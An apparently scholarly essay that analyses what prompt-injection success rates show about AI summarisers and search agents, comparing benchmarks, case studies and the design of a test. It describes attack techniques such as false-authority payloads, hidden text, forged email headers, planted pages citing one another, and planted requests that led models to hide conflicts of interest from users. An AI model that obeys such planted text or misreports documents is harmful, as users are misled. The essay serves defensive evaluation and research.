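Even with well-chosen scenarios, a success rate describes only the system that produced it. The rate can change with the model, the software that selects the text the model reads, and the instructions around that text. Gibney expected other models to behave much like claude-haiku-4-5 in an unguarded pipeline, and readers easily assume that an attack that never failed on one model will work as well on others.

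### The same emails on eight models

*LongPIBench* tests Gibney's expectation almost directly, because one of its tasks is to summarise an email thread and draft a reply. The researchers had GPT-5 write 100 long threads, planted a payload in each, and counted an attack as successful if the summary contained the attacker's link. Five of the six types of payload are simple, such as a bare instruction or one preceded by a claim that the original task is finished. The sixth impersonates someone in authority, such as an IT administrator. The table gives the percentage of threads on which the payloads succeeded without any defences.

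| Model | Five simple payloads | False authority |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 89–92 | 97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39–48 | 83 |
| deepseek-llm-7b-chat | 34–41 | 79 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 33–39 | 77 |
| Apertus 8B | 31–37 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20–25 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 0–3 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0–2 | 68 |

The simple payloads worked about 90 percent of the time on Qwen3 8B and almost never on the two GPT models. Chance can't explain a gap that large, because even three successes in 100 random threads would put the true rate below about 8 percent. With false authority, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models shrinks to 29 percentage points. Whether other models seem to behave similarly therefore depends on which payload is tested. Gibney's payload combined an instruction with a false claim that the visible message was out of date, so it's hard to say which pattern it would follow.

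Part of the gap may come from how the researchers presented the emails. For the GPT models, they put the task in the system prompt, a separate field for the operator's instructions, and the email in the user's message. For Qwen, they joined the task and the email into one user message, much as Gibney's script did. The experiment therefore can't separate the model's own resistance from the benefit of keeping instructions and email apart.

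GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 8B from 2025. The researchers also tested the false-authority payload on two newer models, but reported only averages across the benchmark's four tasks (summarizing, and reviewing papers, résumés and code). The payload's average success rate was 61 percent on GPT-5.6, compared with 79 percent on GPT-4o and 83 percent on GPT-4.1. It was 98 percent on both Qwen3.5-9B and the older Qwen3 8B. A newer version of a model may therefore be more resistant or just as vulnerable.

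### Seventeen configurations, two runs each

In *The Confidence Vulnerability*, Phan (2026) tested summaries in the ordinary ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps. Phan wrote two fake pharmaceutical papers whose authors had serious conflicts of interest, and added text to each that asked AI systems to leave the details of those conflicts out of their summaries. One request appealed to concern for the researchers' reputations, and the other cited an invented editorial policy. A third document, with an honest request, served as a control. The study covered 17 configurations (models with particular settings, such as extended reasoning) and about 350 runs under six kinds of user prompt.

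When the prompt asked only for a summary of the document, 12 of the 17 configurations complied with the request to hide the conflicts. This is good evidence that the weakness extends beyond one model or company, but much weaker evidence about any particular configuration, because most of the results come from two runs per document. A configuration that complies half the time would comply in both runs a quarter of the time, and expose the manipulation in both runs another quarter of the time.

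Phan's own earlier results varied between runs and between test settings. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking and ChatGPT 5.3 Instant had each detected the manipulation in a single run, but neither result held up when he repeated the test. He also discovered that he had run some ChatGPT tests inside a project full of earlier conversations about security. With a warning in the prompt, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant fully disclosed the conflicts in both runs inside that project and in one of two runs in clean conversations.

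Phan's follow-up of about 251 runs used five of the models, with five to ten runs per condition. This time Phan kept the body of the paper the same and changed only the request. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in Gibney's summariser, the appeal to care succeeded in 20 of 20 runs and the appeal to policy in 7 of 20. The second rate is imprecise (its exact two-sided interval is 15 to 59 percent, even assuming independent runs), but the two rates clearly differ. So a perfect score on Haiku 4.5 doesn't carry over even to another request with the same goal, in the same document, on the same model.

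The difference between the two appeals doesn't carry over to other models either. On Gemini 3 Flash Preview, both worked every time, although the model justified the omission in different ways. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the appeal to care worked once in 40 runs and the appeal to policy never did. Someone who compared the payloads only on Gemini would conclude that the wording was irrelevant, even though it looked decisive on Haiku.

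### Where hidden instructions failed

In *LongPIBench* and Phan's study, the model summarised one document or thread. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested models that search the web and combine what they find into a recommendation. It tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each with six types of attack, for a total of 264 attack cases per model. Each model also had 44 clean control cases. An attack succeeded if the answer recommended the attacker's product or service.

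Overall success rates ranged from 0 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows six of the models and three of the attacks. "False consensus" means several planted pages that appear to agree independently, and "citation chain" means planted pages that cite one another.

| Model | Hidden instruction | False consensus | Citation chain | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
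| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 34.1 | 61.4 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 31.4 |

The hidden instruction is the closest of these attacks to Gibney's, and it succeeded in 0 of 44 cases on Claude Haiku 4.5. Gibney's payload succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on the same model, also at temperature 0. The two tests differ in almost every other way. Chen and colleagues placed one altered page among ten search results, let the model search again, and tried to promote an unfamiliar product rather than change an invoice. Their result shows that knowing which model is used is little help in predicting whether a hidden instruction will work, but it doesn't cast doubt on Gibney's count.

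The hidden text seems to have reached the models. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden instructions succeeded in 2.3 percent of cases, but false evidence hidden in the same parts of the page succeeded in 18.2 percent. The model apparently resisted commands better than false claims. X-Labs' follow-up to Gibney's test fits this pattern, since the forged message changed the summary even without a command.

GPT-5.4 mini wrote the planted pages, judged the answers and was also one of the models tested, which could have biased the results in its favour. Attacks on it had the second-lowest success rate. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the attacks and found that this changed at most one of GPT-5.4 mini's results. Claude Opus 4.7 also agreed with all of GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts in a sample of the judged answers.

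A larger model can fail where a smaller one from the same family succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 18 cases that Gemini 3 Flash handled correctly, although both of GPT-5.4 mini's failures were among the 17 of the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. A test on a small model like Gibney's therefore can't be relied on to find everything that would fool a larger one.

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) gives more support to the idea that capable models resist hidden instructions better. In about 40,000 trials, models graded papers, some of which contained such instructions. The instructions had a negligible effect on most leading models and a strong effect on older, smaller ones such as GPT-4o mini. But Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to wordy instructions at the beginning or in the middle of longer papers. In Phan's summaries, capability predicted resistance poorly. OpenAI's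 reasoning model o3 hid the conflicts in both papers, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite exposed them in one.

### Did the payload reach the model?

An attack can also fail because the software never gives the payload to the model. If *d* is the share of runs in which the payload reaches the model, and *c* is the success rate when it does, the overall success rate is

*d* × *c*,

provided the summary never meets the attacker's goal without the payload. In Gibney's test *d* was 1, because the script passed the whole email to the model. Chen and colleagues also guaranteed delivery, by making the first search return the planted pages. If a product delivered Gibney's payload half the time, the attack would succeed in only about half of all runs, even if the model never resisted it.

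The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* measured delivery separately. It tested a summariser of security logs that retrieves the log entries most relevant to the analyst's question and gives only those to the model. A payload hidden in a log entry was meant to make the summary tell analysts to contact the attacker's email address. The researchers tested five open models from 2023 and 2024 under nine conditions, apparently with 50 runs for each combination. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1 percent. The table gives the average success rate across the five models.

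| Logs in the batch | One poisoned log | Repeated poisoned logs | Poisoned log disguised as a relevant event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% | 0% |

In the two conditions marked "never retrieved", the payload didn't reach the model, so their 0 percent success rates don't measure the model's resistance. In the other two conditions with 0 percent, the software retrieved the payload every time and the attack still failed. An earlier version of the test didn't record retrieval, so the researchers couldn't tell these cases apart. Defenders need to know the difference because a change to the search software could quickly produce a high success rate where the payload was never retrieved.

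With ten logs, the attack succeeded in 100 percent of runs on Qwen 2.5 7B, whether the poisoned log was plain or disguised, but the model's average across all nine conditions was 26.4 percent. Phi-3 Mini had the lowest average, 2.4 percent, but the researchers warn against choosing a model on this rate alone. A model may ignore a planted instruction because it is bad at following instructions in general, which would also make it a worse summariser.

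Gibney's email was shorter than most real threads, so it matters whether extra text weakens an attack. In the log test, the success rate fell sharply as the batch grew, even when the payload still reached the model. *LongPIBench* found no such drop in its paper-review task. Without defences, the attack succeeded 92 percent of the time when the model saw only the abstract and 98 percent when it saw the full paper. The effect of length on one summariser therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

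### Cleaning the input

Many products process a document before the model reads it. A summariser that removed all invisible text would have deleted Gibney's entire payload, so the false amount would presumably not have appeared in any of the summaries. Removing invisible text would not have helped against the follow-up email in which the forged message was visible.

Verma and Yadav's study of altered web pages shows how cleaning the pages could change a comparison between models. They gave each model the page's full code as well as its visible text. Comments, descriptive tags and scripts, which a browser doesn't display, contained 31 of the 41 payloads that succeeded on Llama 4 Scout and 13 of the 22 that succeeded on Gemma 9B IT. The rest were in transparent text, which simple extraction tools often keep.

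If a product passed on only the extracted text, including the transparent parts, and the other results stayed the same, the attacks would succeed on 10 of the 140 pages with Llama (about 7 percent) and 9 with Gemma (about 6 percent). This common form of input cleaning would therefore remove most of the difference between the reported rates of 29 percent for Llama and 16 percent for Gemma, which make Llama look almost twice as vulnerable.

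Filters that look for suspicious text can also block legitimate emails. *LongPIBench* tested several on its email threads. Prompt Guard 2, from Meta, caught every payload but also flagged 95 percent of the clean threads. The earlier Prompt Guard flagged only 1 percent of the clean threads but missed 98 percent of the payloads. A product with the newer filter could have an attack success rate of zero and still be almost useless for email.

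PromptLocate, a tool that tries to find and delete the planted passage, reduced the success rate of the false-authority payload on email from 97 to 45 percent. With MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore planted instructions, the rate was 40 percent. The size of this second improvement is uncertain because the researchers name ordinary Llama 3.1 8B as the undefended model but elsewhere give its rate as 70 percent. The 97 percent figure matches Qwen3 8B.

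Defences can also stop working when the input changes. In the paper-review task, the attack never succeeded on MetaSecAlign when the model was given only the abstract, but it succeeded 78 percent of the time when the model was given the whole paper. A defender who tested only short emails could therefore overestimate how safe a model is.

### Prompts, wrappers and updates

Developers can also add a warning to the system prompt. Chen and colleagues gave three models a warning to check sources against one another and treat web content as potentially hostile. Separately, they ran the same models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with its own instructions and tools. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

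| Model | Basic set-up | With warning | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 24.6 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |

The warning made all three models less vulnerable, though by different amounts. OpenClaw helped two of them but made Gemini slightly more vulnerable. The contrast was greater when a single planted page posed as an institutional source. OpenClaw raised that page's success rate from 27 to 59 percent on Gemini but lowered it on the other two models. We therefore can't assume that a wrapper will affect one model as it affects another. Chen and colleagues tested 19 of the 39 possible combinations of 13 models and three set-ups.

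A warning in the prompt doesn't always help. For the false-authority payload on email, *LongPIBench* measured an attack success rate of 98 percent with an added defensive instruction and 97 percent without one. In Phan's study, four models gave worse results when the user mentioned a possible injection and asked for a safe summary. They apparently took "safely" as a reason to protect the researchers, which the planted text was written to make them do.

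The appeal to care fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 in every summary, but when Phan asked how trustworthy the paper was, the model pointed out the problem in 10 of 10 follow-up runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the fake papers trustworthy in 11 of 11 runs. A product that evaluates documents may therefore resist an attack that fools a summariser built on the same model, but only if the model is capable enough.

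The system behind a product's name can also change without the user noticing. Phan lists silent switches between models, hidden system prompts and experiments on users among the things he couldn't control. Chen and colleagues note that a model name can later point to a different model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5.2's safeguards block a cybersecurity or biology request, Anthropic supplies an answer from Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. These safeguards block about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, so the update changed the mix of models behind the product.

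A summary of an invoice would rarely trigger those safeguards, but a summary of a security log might. Researchers testing a product should therefore record the date, the exact model name and how they accessed the model, and anyone who repeats the test later should run new clean controls. Permiso's results for Copilot, for example, describe the product before Microsoft's fix in March 2026.

Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested twelve finished consumer products with one hidden instruction. One assistant obeyed it and three warned the user. A test of only the assistant that obeyed would have produced a 100 percent success rate. The other eight neither obeyed nor warned, which could mean that the model ignored the instruction or that the product removed it before it reached the model. The difference may not matter to a user deciding whether to trust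 the product, but it matters a great deal to a developer planning to use the same model in another product.

### What system cards report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and may help show whether an attack on an older model still works. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Mythos 5 reports the lowest attack success rate up to then on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The September card for Mythos 5.1 describes that model as Anthropic's most robust yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Both results suggest progress since Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from 2025.

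But the cards cover prompt injection under "agentic safety", and their summaries of that work mention coding and computer use, not summarising documents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the newest card, from November, whose corresponding section covers prompt injection "in agentic systems". An agent test typically checks whether planted text can make the model take a harmful action, such as sending data to the attacker. A summariser that reports a false invoice amount takes no such action, so a model could do very well on the agent tests and still repeat the false amount, especially if the payload contains no command for it to refuse.

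A card may also describe the model under conditions that a particular product doesn't share. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. Gibney's summariser used only a two-sentence instruction, so it was closer to the second case. Anthropic's comparison covered harmful requests from users, and the benefit of safety instructions against planted text could be larger or smaller.

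Outside tests can differ from company figures too. VentureBeat's comparison of developer disclosures cites an independent test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at baseline and 78.5 percent of the time in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures. These numbers don't apply to summaries either, but they show how much a success rate can depend on a condition the developer didn't report.

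Newer models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. An invented invoice in an otherwise empty inbox could arouse that suspicion. If that suspicion made the model more careful, the test would understate how often the same payload succeeds in a real inbox.

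## Does a uniform result show a systematic weakness?

A 100 percent success rate does not by itself show a systematic weakness, which has a common cause and appears across most of the target population. An edge-case weakness, which appears only with a narrow set of inputs, wordings or configurations, can produce the same rate if all the tests happen to fall within that set. Whoever fixes the summariser needs to know which kind it is, because a small filter may fix an edge case, while a systematic weakness may require a redesign.

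### Three meanings of "systematic"

Researchers use "systematic" for three properties that need different evidence. A weakness is widespread if the attack succeeds in most of the target population. A random sample of scenarios can show that, even if nobody knows why the attack works. Failures have a common cause if the same flaw produces them all. To show that, a researcher has to remove the suspected flaw, change nothing else, and check whether the failures stop. A weakness is robust if the attack still works when the wording, position or setting changes, and the researcher has to vary these deliberately to show it.

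A weakness can have one of these properties without the others. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested four chat assistants and four coding agents with five kinds of misleading Office documents. Every product failed all ten runs on at least one kind, so failure was widespread. But the two most resistant products had different flaws, so fixing one product's flaw would not fix the other's. In all ten runs, Anthropic's Claude Code reported a number as the spreadsheet stored it, not as Excel displayed it, but it never missed a safety limit in a page footer. Google's Antigravity missed the footer in all ten runs and got the number wrong only once.

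*LongPIBench* uses "systematic" mainly to mean robust. It calls the failure of defences on long documents "systematic rather than scenario-specific" because the failure persisted when the document's format, the payload's position and the attacker's goal changed. But robustness within one task doesn't guarantee the same success rate in another. On an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, the five simple payloads succeeded on every one of the 100 papers and 100 résumés, but on only 20 to 25 percent of email threads and 29 to 34 percent of code changes. A researcher who tested only papers and résumés would have badly overestimated the danger to email. The benchmark's false-authority payload is better evidence of a widespread weakness, with success rates of 70 to 100 percent across the four tasks.

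### What are five successes worth?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose an attack works in 95 percent of scenarios if the weakness is widespread, and in 20 percent if it is an edge case. The probability of five successes in five randomly chosen scenarios is 0.95^5, or 0.77, under the first hypothesis and 0.2^5, or 0.00032, under the second. The result therefore favours a widespread weakness by about 2,400 to 1.

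That ratio depends on the scenarios being random. If the researcher kept these five because the attack worked on them, five out of five was certain under both hypotheses. The ratio is then 1, and the result is no evidence either way. Readers usually don't know whether this happened, so they have to allow for the possibility. If *q* is the chance that the researcher selected the scenarios in this way, the likelihood ratio for *n* successes out of *n* is

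[*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.95^*n*] / [*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.2^*n*].

The last column of the table gives the probability, after five successes, that the weakness is widespread, for a reader who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely.

| Chance of selection | Ratio for 5 of 5 | Ratio for 50 of 50 | Probability after 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,418 | over 10^33 | 99.96% |
| 1% | 75 | 8.6 | 98.7% |
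| 10% | 7.9 | 1.7 | 89% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 64% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Even a 1 percent chance that the scenarios were selected for success removes most of the evidence. A longer perfect run can be weaker evidence than a shorter one. An attack that works 95 percent of the time would succeed in all 50 random scenarios only 8 percent of the time, so a score of 50 out of 50 starts to suggest selection. The formula slightly exaggerates this effect because it assumes that a researcher who selects scenarios can always find enough successes. With an attack that works 20 percent of the time, finding 50 successes would take about 250 attempts, compared with 25 for five.

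Reporting a failure can therefore make a result more convincing. Four successes in five random scenarios favour a widespread weakness by 32 to 1. If researchers who select which scenarios to report would always have dropped the failure, that ratio holds however likely selection was. Four out of five is then stronger evidence than five out of five when the chance of selection exceeds about 2.4 percent.

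Gibney's ten runs were nearly identical, so they count as roughly one success in one scenario. If he had drawn the email at random, the likelihood ratio would be 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. Because he wrote the email for the test, the ratio is closer to 1.

### The argument from a single stream of text

The best argument that the weakness is systematic is based on how language models work. They receive instructions and data in one stream of text, and nothing in their design forces them to treat the two differently. If that is why planted text works, every summariser built on such a model has the same flaw, and even one success is a sign of it, so the argument doesn't depend on the number of successes.

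The argument goes back to *Not what you've signed up for*, in which Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. They argued that applications which feed retrieved documents to a model "blur the line between data and instructions", and compared processing an untrusted document to running a stranger's program. Their list of threats already included false summaries of documents and emails. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems, and found that text on a web page could influence Bing Chat even when the text was invisible to the user. They showed that these attacks were possible but didn't report success rates.

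In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a similar argument by David C, one of its technical directors, titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the field's contents as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, but he thinks developers can make it less likely and limit the damage.

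Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the argument into a theorem. They proved that a model which processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way, without an enforced barrier, can't guarantee perfect protection by itself. Part of the proof concerns how well anyone could tell from the model's internal representation of a text whether it came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

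½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap at all makes some errors unavoidable.

The theorem doesn't determine how many errors there are. Perfect protection is impossible whether the TV is 0.98 or 0.2, but the lowest possible error rate is 1 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second. Pant and colleagues also limit their result to decisions such as refusing a request, using a tool or saving something to memory, so it doesn't cover a false invoice amount in a summary.

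### The same cause, very different rates

If the single stream of text determined how often attacks succeed, models that share this design should have similar success rates. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured the separation directly. They gave a model a task, such as judging the mood of a text, and added an unrelated question with a one-word answer, such as what a group of crows is called. The question appeared once among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once in the text, where it should not. The appearance of the answer ("murder") showed that the model had treated the question as an instruction. The separation score is

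(cases answered among the instructions but not in the text) / (all cases answered among the instructions).

Zverev and colleagues tested nine models on 9,160 cases. The models scored between 13 percent (Phi-3 mini) and 73 percent (Gemma 2B), where 100 percent is perfect. All of them failed often, which supports the idea of a shared flaw. But when the prompt clearly marked which part was data, GPT-4's score rose from 21 to 95 percent, even though its design hadn't changed. GPT-4 may have had an advantage, because the researchers had also used it to write much of the test, and the same approach didn't help Gemma 7B. The models are also old, and the test used harmless questions rather than attacks. The results still show that one underlying flaw is compatible with almost any success rate.

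Results from actual attacks vary as well. Dziemian and colleagues found that some attack strategies in their contest worked across 21 of 41 scenarios and on several model families, which they take as a sign of fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Yet the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many attempts were probably clumsy, so these rates understate what the best attacks can do. The transfer between scenarios may also be overstated, because participants could adapt a strategy that had already worked elsewhere. In Pandey and Bhujang's log study, direct overrides never got a malicious log labelled benign, although they reached the model in the same stream as the payloads that worked.

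Even on one model, the success rate can depend on where the payload appears. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested an agent running GPT-4o mini at temperature 0. The attack succeeded 60 percent of the time when the payload was in the first of five positions and never when it was in the fourth or fifth. Some of that drop could be because the agent sometimes finished its task before reaching the payload.

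Models also seem to distinguish instructions from data better than the single-stream argument suggests. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models the same commands either as requests to carry out or as text to summarise, with and without quotation marks. They trained a simple classifier to identify the command's role from the model's internal state. In the strictest test, they reversed the link between role and quotation marks, so a classifier that relied on punctuation would fail. Given one instruction and one piece of data, the classifier still ranked them correctly about 92 percent of the time. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, did no better than chance. The information was therefore available inside the models, even if it didn't always govern their behaviour.

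Yu and colleagues also ran a partial test for a common cause. They looked for a change to a model's internal state that made attacks from one source fail, then tried it on attacks from other sources. A change derived from attacks in tool outputs cut the success rate of those attacks from 85 to 15 percent, but had almost no effect on attacks through workplace chat or the model's stored memory. Changes derived from chat and memory attacks did work on their own sources, reducing success from 33 to 22 percent for chat and from 62 to 19 percent for memory.

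Changes transferred better between types of attack than between sources. For attacks through workplace chat and office tools, a change derived from three types achieved 70 to 75 percent of the usual reduction on a fourth. This suggests that differently worded attacks from one source share a mechanism. The poor transfer between sources could mean that the attacks work differently, or that they share a cause that this kind of change is too crude to affect.

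### Which part of the payload does the work?

An ablation test removes parts of an attack to find out which ones matter. Gibney's payload was an instruction in hidden text. A researcher could separate the effects of these two features by testing an instruction and plain false content (a false statement that doesn't tell the AI to do anything), each in hidden and visible text. The table shows four possible sets of success rates, in percent.

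| Hidden instruction | Hidden false content | Visible instruction | Visible false content | What matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | The instruction |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Hiding the text |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The combination |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Neither is necessary |

Gibney's result is consistent with every row because he tested only the first column. The X-Labs follow-up tested all four combinations, and its results matched the last row. That leaves the false amount and the forged headers as the obvious explanations. A further test could keep the false amount and remove the headers, or date the forged message earlier than the real one.

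Gibney's character counts also suggest that hiding the text made no difference to the model. The visible and hidden characters add up to exactly the number the model received, so that number doesn't include the formatting code that made the text invisible. The model probably received plain text, with no sign of which parts a person could see. Hiding the text would still matter to the recipient, who can spot a visible forgery by opening the email. Researchers should therefore record separately whether the summary repeats the false statement and whether it mentions the conflict.

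Verma and Yadav's web-page study didn't include this comparison. All the successes came from four of the eight ways of hiding instructions, so the hiding method may have mattered. But every payload was hidden, so the study can't show whether the same instructions would have worked just as well in plain view.

Li provides the best evidence on hidden false content. One test document was a compliance report with a hidden sentence that falsely claimed a security certification. The report contained no instruction to the AI. Gemini, Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot CLI and Codex repeated the claim in all ten runs, Claude Code did so in two, and ChatGPT and Antigravity never did.

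Most of these products don't read an Office file as it appears on screen. A program first extracts the text, and it may include hidden sentences or leave out visible footers. To look for the cause, Li gave this extracted text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, with a neutral question about the document. All three gave the attacker's answer in all ten runs for each of four kinds of document. When Li replaced the text with text extracted from a clean document and changed nothing else, the models gave the correct answer every time.

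Next, Li made 28 more documents with different claims, wordings and hiding places. The models gave the attacker's answer in all 84 cases. When Li instead gave them text from a program that reconstructs what a person would see, none of the 84 answers was wrong. This is much stronger evidence for a common cause than another 84 successful attacks would have been, because the attacks stopped working when Li removed the suspected flaw. The new documents also provide some evidence that the result is robust, though Li designed all of them around the same four mechanisms.

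The models in Li's tests accurately reported text that a person would never have seen. They hadn't mistaken data for instructions, as in the single-stream argument, because the documents contained no instructions. Better extraction would therefore help, but training a model to ignore planted commands wouldn't. A researcher who saw only a perfect score could easily have blamed the wrong flaw.

Researchers can also change one factor at a time, but this can miss combinations. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* compared four styles of payload, including plain commands and appeals to authority, only at the position where attacks worked best. It found no statistically significant differences between them, though the difference between authority and plain commands came close (*p* = 0.054). The wording might matter more at positions where the attack is weaker.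 A small test can also miss a real effect of wording, and false authority had a large advantage in *LongPIBench*'s email task.

### A test that could go either way

A useful test must allow for results that would count against a systematic weakness. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one summariser has such a weakness when it handles a company's supplier emails. As in the earlier sampling example, the target population can be a month's supplier emails, each combined with one of three goals.

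The researcher draws 60 scenarios at random and publishes the list before writing any payloads, so scenarios can't be selected by their results. The researcher uses 20 of them to develop payloads and leaves the other 40 unused until the final test. No email appears in both groups, even with a different goal.

The 12 payloads consist of three wordings for each of four types: hidden instructions, visible instructions, hidden false content and visible false content. Khodayari and Acharya's classification of instructions planted on real web pages, by where they sit, what carries them and whether people can see them, could help the researcher choose realistic versions. A colleague who hasn't seen the development results writes one wording of each type, to test whether the attack depends on phrases the researcher has tuned.

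Each email also needs two controls. One is the clean email, and the other has a harmless passage of the same length in the same place as the payload. The second control shows whether any added text would disturb the summary. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, took a similar precaution when they built a benchmark for detecting hidden instructions in PDFs, pairing altered files with harmless counterparts made from the same original. They also kept related files together when they split the data, and checked whether detectors could rely on shortcuts, such as traces left by the program that made the files. One text-based detector got a perfect score on unseen files but failed those checks. A judge of summaries could pick up on similar traces, so it shouldn't be told which version of the email it is judging.

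With three runs of each version, the final test takes 40 × 14 × 3, or 1,680 runs. A payload succeeds in a scenario if at least two of the three runs meet the attacker's goal. The researcher then repeats the test with the suspected flaw removed, which brings the total to 3,360 runs. For Gibney's pipeline, removing the flaw would mean separating the headers from the body and marking the email as untrusted data.

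Before starting, the researcher publishes the results that would count for and against each property. All counts are out of the 40 unused scenarios.

| Property | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread | The best payload from development succeeds in 26 or more | It succeeds in 14 or fewer |
| Robust | The colleague's wordings also succeed in 26 or more | They succeed in 14 or fewer |
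| Common cause | Removing the flaw brings every successful payload down to 14 or fewer | Some payloads fall to 14 or fewer, but others stay at 26 or more |

The limits of 26 and 14 come from the binomial distribution. If the true success rate were 50 percent, a payload would succeed in 26 or more scenarios 4 percent of the time, and in 14 or fewer equally rarely. A result between those limits doesn't establish whether the true rate is above or below 50 percent. An attack that works in 95 percent of scenarios should succeed in about 38, and one that works in 20 percent in about eight, so the test would almost always distinguish the two.

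If every payload stops working after the researcher removes a flaw, that flaw was probably necessary for all of them. If some still work, the evidence about a common cause is less clear, because those payloads may rely on a different flaw or the repair may have been incomplete. The researcher could check by trying a second repair that targets the same flaw in another way.

A summariser may also have some of these properties without the others. Suppose that visible false messages succeed in 35 scenarios and instructions in only five, and that separating the headers from the body changes neither figure. The summariser would then have a widespread weakness, but training it to ignore planted instructions would leave most of the problem in place.

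## What does the rate say about risk in real use?

A success rate measured in a laboratory describes the summariser, but the danger to its users also depends on what attackers do and how readers use the summary. A narrow weakness that a criminal finds can do much more harm than a widespread one that nobody exploits. Researchers disagree about how much one can infer about the danger from the rate alone.

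### Worst case and average case

Security researchers tend to think that one dependable attack is enough. Attackers don't draw payloads at random. They look for one that works and send it to someone with vulnerable software, so the thousands of payloads that fail protect nobody. Abdelnabi and colleagues take this position in their report on the LLMail-Inject contest, where they call worst-case testing against motivated and knowledgeable attackers a fundamental part of security research. If P(*a*) is the chance that payload *a* succeeds against a given summariser, they want to know

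max P(*a*), over every payload *a* that an attacker could use.

A single payload that almost always works puts this maximum close to 1, however badly the others do.

Measurement researchers reply that such a result says little about risk without a distribution of attacks and of the people exposed to them. Khodayari and Acharya object that earlier work mostly asked whether prompt injection can succeed under controlled conditions, and left open how common it is and whether it has any effect in practice. The quantity that interests them is closer to an average,

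Σ *w*(*a*) P(*a*),

where *w*(*a*) is the share of all summaries whose source contains payload *a*. If Gibney's payload turned up in one email in a billion, its perfect record would add one billionth to this sum.

The two groups answer different questions, and a user may need either answer. A company deciding whether a summariser may pass invoice amounts straight to its payment system needs to know the worst case, because a single successful attack could be expensive and criminals would have a reason to look for one. The same company needs to know the average case when it decides whether to spend its security budget on defending against attacks on summarisers or against stolen passwords.

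The average can also change, because the weights *w*(*a*) depend on what attackers choose to do, and a payload that works reliably will attract imitators. A low average this year is therefore weak evidence of a low average next year. This is a good reason to take a worst-case result seriously before anyone has used the attack, but the result is still not an estimate of current risk.

### When attackers can try again

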